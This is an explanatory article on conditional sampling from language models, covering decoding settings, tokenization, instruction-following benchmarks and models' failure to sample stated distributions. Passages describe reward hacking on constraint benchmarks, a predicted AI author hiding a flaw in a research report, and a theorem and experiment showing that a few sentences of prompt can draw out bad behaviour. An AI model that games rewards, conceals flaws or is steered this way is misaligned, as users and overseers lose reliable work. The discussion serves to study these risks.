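# Conditional sampling from autoregressive language models: what it can do, where it fails, and what this means for alignment methods

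## How a model samples text after a prefix

Conditional sampling from a language model means drawing text at random from the model's probability distribution, subject to some condition. The condition may be that the text starts with certain words, follows an instruction, or has some property once finished, such as a rhyme in the last line. Almost every use of a language model involves such a condition. Several methods developers use to try to make models more useful or safer also involve one, such as picking the best of many outputs or training a model on text it has generated. How well those methods work depends partly on which conditions a model meets exactly and which it only tends to meet.

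### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words and often include the preceding space. Given a prefix (the text so far), the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. If the sampled token is "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the program samples a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. A model that generates text this way, left to right with each token depending on those before it, is called autoregressive.

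The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook example, the chance that the prefix continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences, but an autoregressive model's network computes every factor on the right-hand side directly.

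Real vocabularies are too large to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy model that writes strings of exactly two tokens. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second token is *x* or *y* with probability 0.5 each. After *b*, it is *x* with probability 0.9 or *y* with probability 0.1. Multiplying the two token probabilities gives the probability of each possible string: 0.30 for *ax*, 0.30 for *ay*, 0.36 for *bx* and 0.04 for *by*.

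### Why continuing a prefix is exact

Suppose we want a string from the toy model that begins with b. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of bx among such strings is P(bx) / P(b) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, and the probability of by is 0.1. These are the probabilities the model already assigns to x and y as the second token after b.

The same holds for a prefix of any length. The chain rule gives the joint probability of a k-token prefix and its continuation as a product of next-token probabilities, in which the first k factors multiply to the probability of the prefix. Dividing by that probability cancels those factors, so the conditional probability of the continuation is the product of the next-token probabilities that the model computes as it generates. Fixing the prefix and sampling from there therefore draws from the exact conditional distribution, with no correction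 afterwards. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, call exact sampling in this case "immediate".

The prefix's probability also doesn't affect how many tries it takes to sample a continuation. If b had a probability of one in a billion, sampling from b would still take one try, while a program that generated strings from scratch and threw away those that didn't begin with b would need about a billion tries per success.

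"Exact" here means that the samples follow the model's own probabilities. If those probabilities poorly match what people write after b, the samples will too.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

Many systems don't sample directly from the model's probabilities because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, doing so picks an odd token fairly often, which spoils the sentence. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is significant.

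One remedy is to adjust the temperature, τ. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one favours the more likely tokens. In the textbook example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four candidate words are nearly equally likely. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding gives the same output every time for the same prefix, and that output tends to be generic and repetitive. Another remedy is top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least p, then drops the rest and rescales.

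All of these settings act on one next-token distribution at a time. On the toy model, greedy decoding starts with a, which has probability 0.6, rather than b, which has 0.4. After a, x and y are equally likely, so either choice gives a string of probability 0.30. The most likely string is bx, at 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the first token without considering that x follows b with probability 0.9. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* describe greedy decoding as an approximation to the search for the most likely output. Beam search approximates it better by keeping several partial texts at each step, the top B in the notation of the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture. With B = 2, it would keep both a and b and find bx.

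Temperature has the same limitation. At τ = 0.5, the toy model's first token is a with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The strings ax and ay rise to about 0.35 each and bx falls from 0.36 to 0.30, so a setting meant to favour likely text makes the most likely string rarer. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, explain that this happens because the rescaling applies independently at each step and ignores how a token affects the likelihood of what follows. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts would favour bx, but it would take much more computation.

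Not every user can change these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature and top-p out of their requests. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for an earlier model in the family, gives a fixed temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, which is close to plain sampling. Experiments that vary these settings therefore need other models, such as those with downloadable weights.

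### How far apart two distributions are

Each setting changes the distribution over finished texts, and numbers help show by how much. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is the probability-weighted average of −ln p, where p is each outcome's probability, and its unit is the nat. A distribution with one certain outcome has zero entropy. The toy model's distribution over four strings has an entropy of 1.22 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.39 if all four were equally likely.

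The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions q and p is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. It is also the largest possible difference between their probabilities for the same event. The KL divergence of q from p is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over samples x from q.

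The table shows all three applied to the toy model. TV and KL compare each changed distribution with plain sampling, and the changed distribution is the first argument of KL. Greedy decoding breaks its tie in favour of x.

| Sampling | ax | ay | bx | by | Entropy (nats) | TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.304 | 0.004 | 1.12 | 0.092 | 0.039 |
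| Top-p 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

In the top-p row, the token x alone passes the threshold of 0.8 after b, so top-p sampling drops y and moves the 0.04 probability of by to bx. TV is half of 0.04 + 0.04, which is 0.04. Only bx contributes to the KL sum, which is 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.36) = 0.042.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The KL divergence from plain sampling to top-p is infinite because plain sampling sometimes produces "by" and top-p never does. A change can also be larger than another in TV but smaller in KL. Here, temperature moves more than twice as much probability as top-p, but its KL divergence to plain sampling is slightly smaller.

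### Three requests that look alike

A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, depending on which is more likely in text of that kind. A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further on examples of instructions with good responses, people's preferences between responses, or rewards for correct answers. It still generates text one token at a time by the same procedure, but with different next-token probabilities.

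A user can ask either model to continue a passage, follow an instruction, or produce a text with a certain property. All three requests reach the model as text, but the model's construction guarantees only that it can continue a prefix.

An instruction is itself a prefix. If someone types "write a string that ends in x", the model returns an exact sample from its distribution over text that follows those words. The chain rule doesn't guarantee that the string will end in x. The model complies to the extent that training made compliant text likely. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with questions. A model trained on many pages where answers follow questions will have "Charles" as a likely token after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", and then "Darwin" after "Charles". Further training on hundreds of thousands of instructions with their responses extends this to requests in general.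 This training can make compliance very reliable, but the reliability should be measured case by case.

Now suppose the person wants a draw from the toy model's own distribution, restricted to strings that end in x. The remaining strings are ax, with probability 0.30, and bx, with 0.36. Dividing each by their total of 0.66 gives the exact conditional distribution, 0.45 for ax and 0.55 for bx. A correct sampler must therefore begin with b more often than with a, although the model by itself begins with a 60% of the time. Choosing the first token correctly requires computing how likely strings that start with a or b are to end in x. This is simple arithmetic with four strings, but Pachet and Roy prove that the computation is intractable for autoregressive models in general.

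### Prefixes that end inside a token

The guarantee for prefixes also has a gap, because it applies to sequences of tokens and people type characters. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally cuts a given text in only one way, and the model is trained only on text cut that way. A prompt that stops in the middle of what would have been a single token forces a cut where the training data had none.

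*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The prompt "Hello wor" becomes the tokens "Hello" and " wor". The obvious next token is "ld", but the model gives it a probability of only about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, the single token " world" has a probability of about 0.03, so adding three correct letters to the prompt makes the right completion about sixty times less likely. This happens because " world" is one token in the training data, so the token " wor" never comes before "ld". In effect, the token boundary after " wor" is evidence that the word is not "world".

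What the user wanted was a condition on characters. Hayase and colleagues write it as a ratio:

P(completion | prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + completion) / P(text starts with prompt)

Both probabilities on the right cover every token sequence whose text starts with those characters, including sequences whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. They can be much higher than the probabilities of the particular tokens that spell those characters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you going to finish that?* that after "natural language", Llama 3.2 gives the token " processing" a probability of 0.788 and the tokens that spell " processin" a probability of 0.0000135. But any text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin", so the probability that the next characters are " processin" must be at least 0.788.

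Requiring a text to begin with given characters is a condition on the finished text, but a mild one, because only the last few tokens of the prompt are uncertain. ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, builds a small tree of all valid token sequences that cover the prompt, with at most the final token extending past its end. It computes the probability of each sequence, draws one accordingly, and continues with ordinary sampling from there. The result is exact except for any probability the model wrongly places on token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. On English text cut at random points, ByteSampler raised OLMo2-1B's accuracy at predicting the next character from 29.5% to 81.6%. Token healing, a simpler fix that removes the last token and regenerates it to match the removed characters, reached 71.6%. Correcting the prompt with ByteSampler takes less than one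 extra token of computation on average.

How often this matters depends on the language. Common tokenizers attach a space to the word after it and don't let tokens run across spaces, so an English prompt that ends in a complete word with no trailing space is safe. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In program code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for most tokenizers. Chat systems mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply.

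To measure the effect on output, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the start of the repetition, cut at a word boundary that fell inside a token. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, continued the Chinese sentences correctly 15% of the time, compared with 94% when the cut moved back to the nearest token boundary. On code, the same change raised accuracy from 5% to 88%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. The researchers suspect that larger models have learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, in which case making models larger won't fix the problem. With ByteSampler, Qwen3-32B was correct 100% of the time in all three test domains (Chinese, German and code).

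## Instructions as conditions

### An instruction as evidence

A base model treats an instruction like any other prefix, so how it continues "Write a string that ends in x." depends on where such sentences usually appear. They are followed by a string in an answer key, but by another exercise in an exam paper.

One way to describe this is to suppose that every text comes from a hidden source, such as a particular writer, website or type of document, and that the prefix is evidence about which one. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model this way, as a weighted mixture of the sources in its training data. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a source c after a prefix:

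P(c | prefix) = P(c) × P(prefix | c) / P(prefix)

The probability of the next token is the average of what each source would write next, using these weights.

The toy model fits this description. Suppose two writers, Ann and Ben, each produced half of its training text. Ann always starts with *a* and then writes *x* 42% of the time. Ben starts with *b* 80% of the time and *a* 20%, and writes *x* 90% of the time after either letter. Together they produce the four strings with the toy model's probabilities. For example, *ax* has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.30. After the prefix *a*, the probability that Ann is the writer rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, and the probability of *x* is 0.83 × 0.42 + 0.17 × 0.9 = 0.50. After *b*, the writer must be Ben, and the probability of *x* is 0.9.

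An instruction to a base model works in the same way. Suppose that after "Write a string that ends in x." the weights are 0.8 on exam papers and 0.2 on answer keys. The user then adds "Answer:", which comes next 2% of the time in exam papers and 60% in answer keys. The weight on answer keys rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.016), or 0.88. The user wants the same thing as before, but a string is now far more likely to follow. A prompt changes only the evidence in Bayes' rule. Some researchers describe activation steering, which edits the model's internal state, as changing the prior weights P(c) instead.

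The hidden sources describe the model's probabilities, and nothing in the network has to correspond to them. The toy model would have the same four probabilities if Ann started with *a* 90% of the time and wrote *x* 34% of the time, while Ben started with *a* 30% of the time and wrote *x* 98% of the time. No amount of output could show which pair of writers is real. The description is also only approximate for real networks, because training brings their probabilities close to those of the training text without matching them exactly. The approximation is least reliable for prefixes unlike anything in that text.

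### An instruction as a request

Post-training makes a compliant reply likely after an instruction, regardless of what would have followed the same words on the web. Kutomanov (2026) describes two early results in *Instruction Capacity*. FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on more than 60 tasks phrased as instructions, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds FLAN had not been trained on. People also preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

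The mixture description can account for some effects of post-training, which may shift weight towards sources in which a helpful assistant replies. But training on rewards can also favour text that no source in the original data would have produced, and then the model's output is no longer a guess about existing documents.

### How often models comply

Many benchmarks use constraints that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. IFEval, from 2023, has about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraint, and the best models now score close to 100%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can also follow unfamiliar constraints. Its benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models at the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored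 below 50%, which suggests that developers had trained them too narrowly on IFEval's types.

Scores have risen since. *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%. But the ranking doesn't follow general ability. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that developed IFBench, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index.

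Developers can train for such tests directly, but this can make answers worse in other ways. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters whenever a program confirmed that its output met the constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found that training on IFBench's companion set of constraints often led to reward hacking, where measured reward rises while true quality falls. Reward hacking was much less likely when the reward also covered the text's content.

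#### Several constraints at once

If a model meets each of eight constraints 80% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all eight only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how often 15 models met every constraint in prompts with up to 12 constraints. The best model, GPT-5.5, did so in more than half of its responses with up to six constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate had fallen to half or less by three constraints.

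Vasileva found only weak correlations between failures on different constraints, so compounding explains most of the decline. This isn't apparent from the pooled figures alone. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time. If failures were independent, they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸), but they did so 5.7% of the time. At least part of the gap comes from averaging over models of very different strength, because the strongest ones produce most of the full passes. Planning before writing didn't change how many constraints a model could handle, and self-correction or picking the best of five attempts added only one or two.

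In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in conversations where users add constraints over several turns. They kept only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight tries. Even so, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4% of the tasks that a program could check. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%. In conversations of four to ten turns, models broke constraints from early turns no more often than recent ones. Longer conversations may differ. Kutomanov describes a 50-turn benchmark in which compliance with even a single constraint fell by more than 11%.

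How well a model follows a constraint also depends on how much of the text the constraint covers. Goldstein and colleagues asked models to write documents with constraints on either particular sections or the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on section constraints and 0.71 on whole-document constraints, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88 and 0.65. No model scored above 0.85 on any of the whole-document sets, even though these contained far fewer constraints. A section's constraint no longer applies once the model has written that section, but any later sentence can still break a constraint on the whole document.

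#### Length limits and wording

Models follow length limits inconsistently. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), average lengths stayed below every stated cap, ranging from 98% of a 50-word cap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 28% of a 1,000-word cap for Grok 4. But *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) limited military planning briefs to 3,000 words and cut off anything beyond that, and only 285 of at least 480 briefs stayed clear of the limit. The best models are reliable for short ranges, such as 30 to 60 words. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B kept to the range every time, while the weakest models did so less than half the time.

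Exact counts are harder, and compliance depends on how the user phrases the request. Zhan, Hu and colleagues asked eleven models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and changed only the wording of the constraint (*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, 2026).

| Wording | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
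| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Negation doesn't explain the differences, since the double negative did as well as the plain request. In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hidden-source description, in which the model infers what the user wants and then does it. People understood the wordings to mean the same thing, so an ideal reader would comply equally often with each. A benchmark score based on one wording therefore partly measures the effect of that wording.

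#### Conflicting instructions

Chat systems usually place a system prompt from the developer before the user's messages. Developers want the system prompt to take priority when the two conflict, but the chain rule doesn't rank parts of a prefix by authority, so they have to train this priority into the model. This training hasn't always worked. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an experiment in which models responded more to signs of authority or expertise in an instruction than to its formal rank. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction 47.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.3% of the time. Both models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones.

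### What a pass rate leaves out

A pass rate is the share of outputs that meet the constraints. It doesn't depend on how often the model produces each acceptable output relative to the others, so it can't distinguish a model that samples from the exact conditional distribution from one that merely complies.

A model can follow an instruction every time and still be further from the exact conditional distribution than a model that ignores the instruction. For example, when the instruction is to produce a string that ends in *x*, the toy model's exact conditional distribution is 0.45 for *ax* and 0.55 for *bx*. A model that always outputs *bx* passes 100% of the time, but its total variation distance from that distribution is 0.45. A model that ignores the instruction and samples as usual passes only 66% of the time, but its distance is 0.34.

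Someone who wants a single usable string should still prefer the model that follows instructions more reliably. The frequencies matter when someone draws many outputs and treats them as a sample, for example to estimate how often a kind of response occurs or to build varied training data. Most of these benchmarks can't detect errors in these frequencies. Vasileva, for instance, used greedy decoding, which can't measure frequencies. Measuring them requires repeated samples and a known target, as in experiments that ask models for outcomes with stated probabilities.

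### Conditioning a predictor on chosen situations

If a prompt is evidence about the world behind a text, a user could get useful work from a model by choosing that evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a proposal for using powerful models safely. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that turns events into training text. The prompt serves as words the camera has already recorded. The model infers what state of the world would explain them and predicts the text that would follow.

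A user might give the model the first notes of a research project and ask for the report that appeared a year later. To predict the report well, the model would have to predict the research. This approach is appealing for safety because a predictor has no goal of its own to pursue in the report. An earlier forum post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, gives the example of a prompt about wanting a lot of paperclips. According to the post, the prompt should lead to a story about someone buying paperclips in a shop, because that is the likely continuation, even if some extreme plan would be much more effective.

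Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the predicted author may be another AI system, possibly a malicious one, without the user knowing. Ambitious requests make this more likely, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a prompt describes a future in which AI systems write 10% of research reports, and one in 100 of their reports contains a breakthrough of the kind the user wants, compared with one in 10,000 of the reports by people. If a report contains such a breakthrough, the probability that an AI system wrote it is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00009), or about 92%. If that system would hide a flaw in its report, an accurate prediction of the report includes the flaw.

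The proposed remedy is to choose prompts that make a human author likely. This is difficult because a user can condition only on text, not directly on who wrote it. An AI system could also have written a line saying that a human wrote the report. Including dates and web addresses in the training data would help, but people and machines can fake them. Asking for less impressive work also reduces the risk that the model will imitate an AI author, but it makes the output less useful.

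Another objection is that post-trained models may no longer be predictors in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues count some kinds of fine-tuning as conditioning, but they are unsure whether the predictor view suits models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences between outputs supply the reward. The forum post raises the possibility that such training turns a predictor directly into a system that pursues goals. The reward hacking on constraint benchmarks is modest evidence for the objection. A model can earn the reward by avoiding repeated words so strictly that its recipe is no longer a recipe, which is a poor prediction of what a cook would write. The proposal is therefore better supported for base models than for the post-trained models that most people use. Applying it to post-trained models would require evidence that they still infer a plausible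 situation and predict from it.

### Prompts that bring out unlikely behaviour

The inference that makes a prompt useful can also undo a developer's training. Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, which they summarise as follows: if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt makes that behaviour likely. They give each sentence a score from −1 for bad behaviour to +1 for good behaviour, and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

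P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is the well-behaved rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of P₋ after a prompt are α / (1 − α) times P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt). An attacker therefore needs a prompt that is much more probable under P₋. One way to find it is to sample sentences from P₋ itself. If each of them adds at least β to the logarithm of the probability ratio on average, a suitable prompt needs no more than about this many sentences:

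(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

After that prompt, the model's expected score is within ε of the worst-case limit γ, a negative number that the average score of P₋ never exceeds. A small α gives little protection because the formula depends only on its logarithm. With α at one in a million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If α is a thousand times smaller, five sentences are needed.

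Other defences also lengthen the attack but don't prevent it. Drawing n responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds (ln n)/β sentences, which is less than one when n = 100 and β = 5. A protective system prompt adds a number of sentences roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies become evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. This assumes text counts as evidence regardless of who wrote it, but models may partly recognise their own text.

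Any distribution can be split into two components, but the theorem requires P₋ to behave badly on average after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. A non-zero probability of bad behavior does not guarantee that such a split exists. For example, if a model writes a rude sentence 1% of the time, independently of everything before it, no prompt can raise that probability. The mixture assumption fails for this model because a persistently rude component would often produce 100-sentence texts that are mostly rude, while the model produces them with a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰. The component's weight would therefore have to be almost zero, and it would shrink further as the texts got longer.

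The toy model shows a milder limit. It ends a string in *y* 34% of the time, and the most favourable prefix, *a*, raises that to 50%. The increase stops there because one token isn't enough to rule out Ben, and even Ann writes *y* only 58% of the time.

The assumption is therefore plausible for sustained behaviour, such as that of a consistently hostile writer, and much less plausible for isolated slips. Neural language models normally assign non-zero probability to every token, and therefore to every behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee the persistent component that the proof requires.

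Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. They couldn't extract P₋ from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to show a bad behaviour and prompted the original with sentences sampled from the copy. The original's distribution moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to the length they estimated from the theory. A protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimate of β was about five times smaller for the base model, which suggests that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

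The results fit the mixture assumption but don't confirm it, because a model that just continued in the tone of its context would behave much the same way. The copy stands in for a component that may not exist, and the estimates of α and β come from a curve fitted to the first three sentences. The experiment covered two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, in one family of models. It is good evidence that a prompt of a few sentences could overcome Llama 2's training on those behaviours, but it can't establish that such a prompt exists for every behaviour of every later model.

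## Asking a model to follow a stated probability distribution

A prompt can state how often each answer should appear, for example "Answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3." This provides a known target distribution, which most instruction benchmarks lack. To test a model, researchers send the same prompt in hundreds of independent calls, ask for one answer each time, and compare the answer frequencies with the stated probabilities.

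A language model could in principle pass this test perfectly. The program that samples its tokens supplies the randomness, so the model only has to give "A" a next-token probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3.

Even a perfect sampler would usually not match the target exactly in a finite number of draws. Over 200 flips of a fair coin, its average total variation distance (TV) from the target would be about 0.03. Over 200 uniform draws from the numbers 1 to 100, it would be about 0.27, because many numbers would by chance come up too often or not at all. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) subtracts this expected error from its results. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) avoids sampling error by computing each number's probability from the model's next-token probabilities, which is possible only for models with downloadable weights.

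### Independent calls and long lists

The largest test of this kind, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), covers 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 distributions, from a weighted coin to distributions with frequent extreme values. Each model generated 1,000 draws from each distribution twice, once with a separate call for each draw and once with all 1,000 numbers in a single reply. A model passed if a standard statistical test found no significant difference between its draws and the target distribution at the 1% level.

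When the models wrote all the numbers in one reply, their median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution out of 15, and the best model, GPT-4o, passed 40%. In separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other, Llama 4 Scout, passed only the weighted coin.

With 1,000 draws, such a test also detects fairly small errors, but many of these errors were large. The coin was supposed to give a 1 with probability 0.7. In separate calls, seven models missed this probability by about 0.3, the same error a model would make by always answering 1.

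Lists match the target distribution better because the earlier numbers are part of the prefix for the later ones. A model that has written too many high numbers can compensate with low ones, but the draws are then no longer independent. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro that repeated the same values every ten numbers. Across many lists, the first numbers also did not follow the target distribution. A list may be good enough when only the proportions matter, but not when the draws have to be unpredictable.

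Gu and colleagues give an example where unpredictability matters. They told three Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one per call, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who learns how often the model inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the model chose uniformly, the attack would succeed 75% of the time. It would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each of which had one server it almost never inspected.

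### The gap between describing and sampling

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran most of the tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it never did, but it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

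Stating the probabilities didn't make GPT-4o's answers match them. With a target of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, it answered A in all 200 calls. With the two probabilities swapped, it answered B in all 200. The stated probabilities therefore affected only which answer the model repeated. In another test, the model had to choose 1 or 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. It answered 1 every time. It followed the rule against 2, 3 and 4, which a single answer can break, but not the requirement to choose 1 and 5 equally often, which can only be checked over many answers.

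Across five targets, the mean total variation distance (TV) was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, such as telling the model about its bias, showing it example draws or asking it to reason step by step, gave values between 0.43 and 0.52. When GPT-4o instead wrote down the probabilities and an ordinary program drew from them, the mean TV was 0.03.

Asking for a list of 20 draws in one reply also gave an error of 0.03. The lists were in nearly the same order each time, and the coin lists tended to alternate between heads and tails, so the model seems to have constructed the right proportions instead of drawing at random. With lists of only one item, the error was again between 0.30 and 0.60.

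The comparison between 0.52 and 0.03 makes the model's knowledge look more impressive than it is, because the prompts stated the target distribution and GPT-4o only had to repeat it. A test in which the model must estimate the distribution itself is more informative.

#### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and pool the answers across many personas. This assumes that each call is a random draw from the answers that people of that kind would give.

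Jang and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center. They asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and political party. The mean total variation distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they asked the model directly for the distribution of answers, with no personas, it was 0.22. Matching the personas to the people who had actually answered each question made no significant difference.

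One cause is a lack of variation within personas. In a smaller experiment with 50 calls for each pair of persona and question, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. A real person might be just as consistent, but a persona with six attributes represents many people who disagree. Randomly changing the question's wording and the order of the options between calls lowered the mean TV from 0.46 to 0.36. That helps when a simulation needs individual answers, but asking for the distribution was still more accurate. Even 0.22 is a large error for a survey, and it could be larger for populations whose opinions are poorly documented in the training data.

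#### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five other models, again with 200 calls per test.

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Mean TV over five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
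| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |

GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4o but still far from a reliable sampler. All five newer models could write lists of 20 with proportions within 0.05 of every target. These studies don't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the current size of the problem is unclear. The server results for Gemini 3.5 Flash suggest that general progress doesn't automatically remove it.

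### How post-training narrows the choice

Base models follow stated distributions better than the post-trained models built from them. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Jang and colleagues measured the mean TV over their five targets:

| Stage | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example responses | 0.321 |
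| After training on preferences between responses | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't measure the effect of any stage on its own. Additional training doesn't always cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues the text-prediction training of the Qwen2.5 base model, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

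The prompts might also explain part of the gap, because the base models saw three worked examples and the post-trained models saw none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that used the same prompt for every model. They took the difference in weights between OLMo-2's base model and the version trained on example responses, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.317 with the full difference added and 0.410 with 125% of it.

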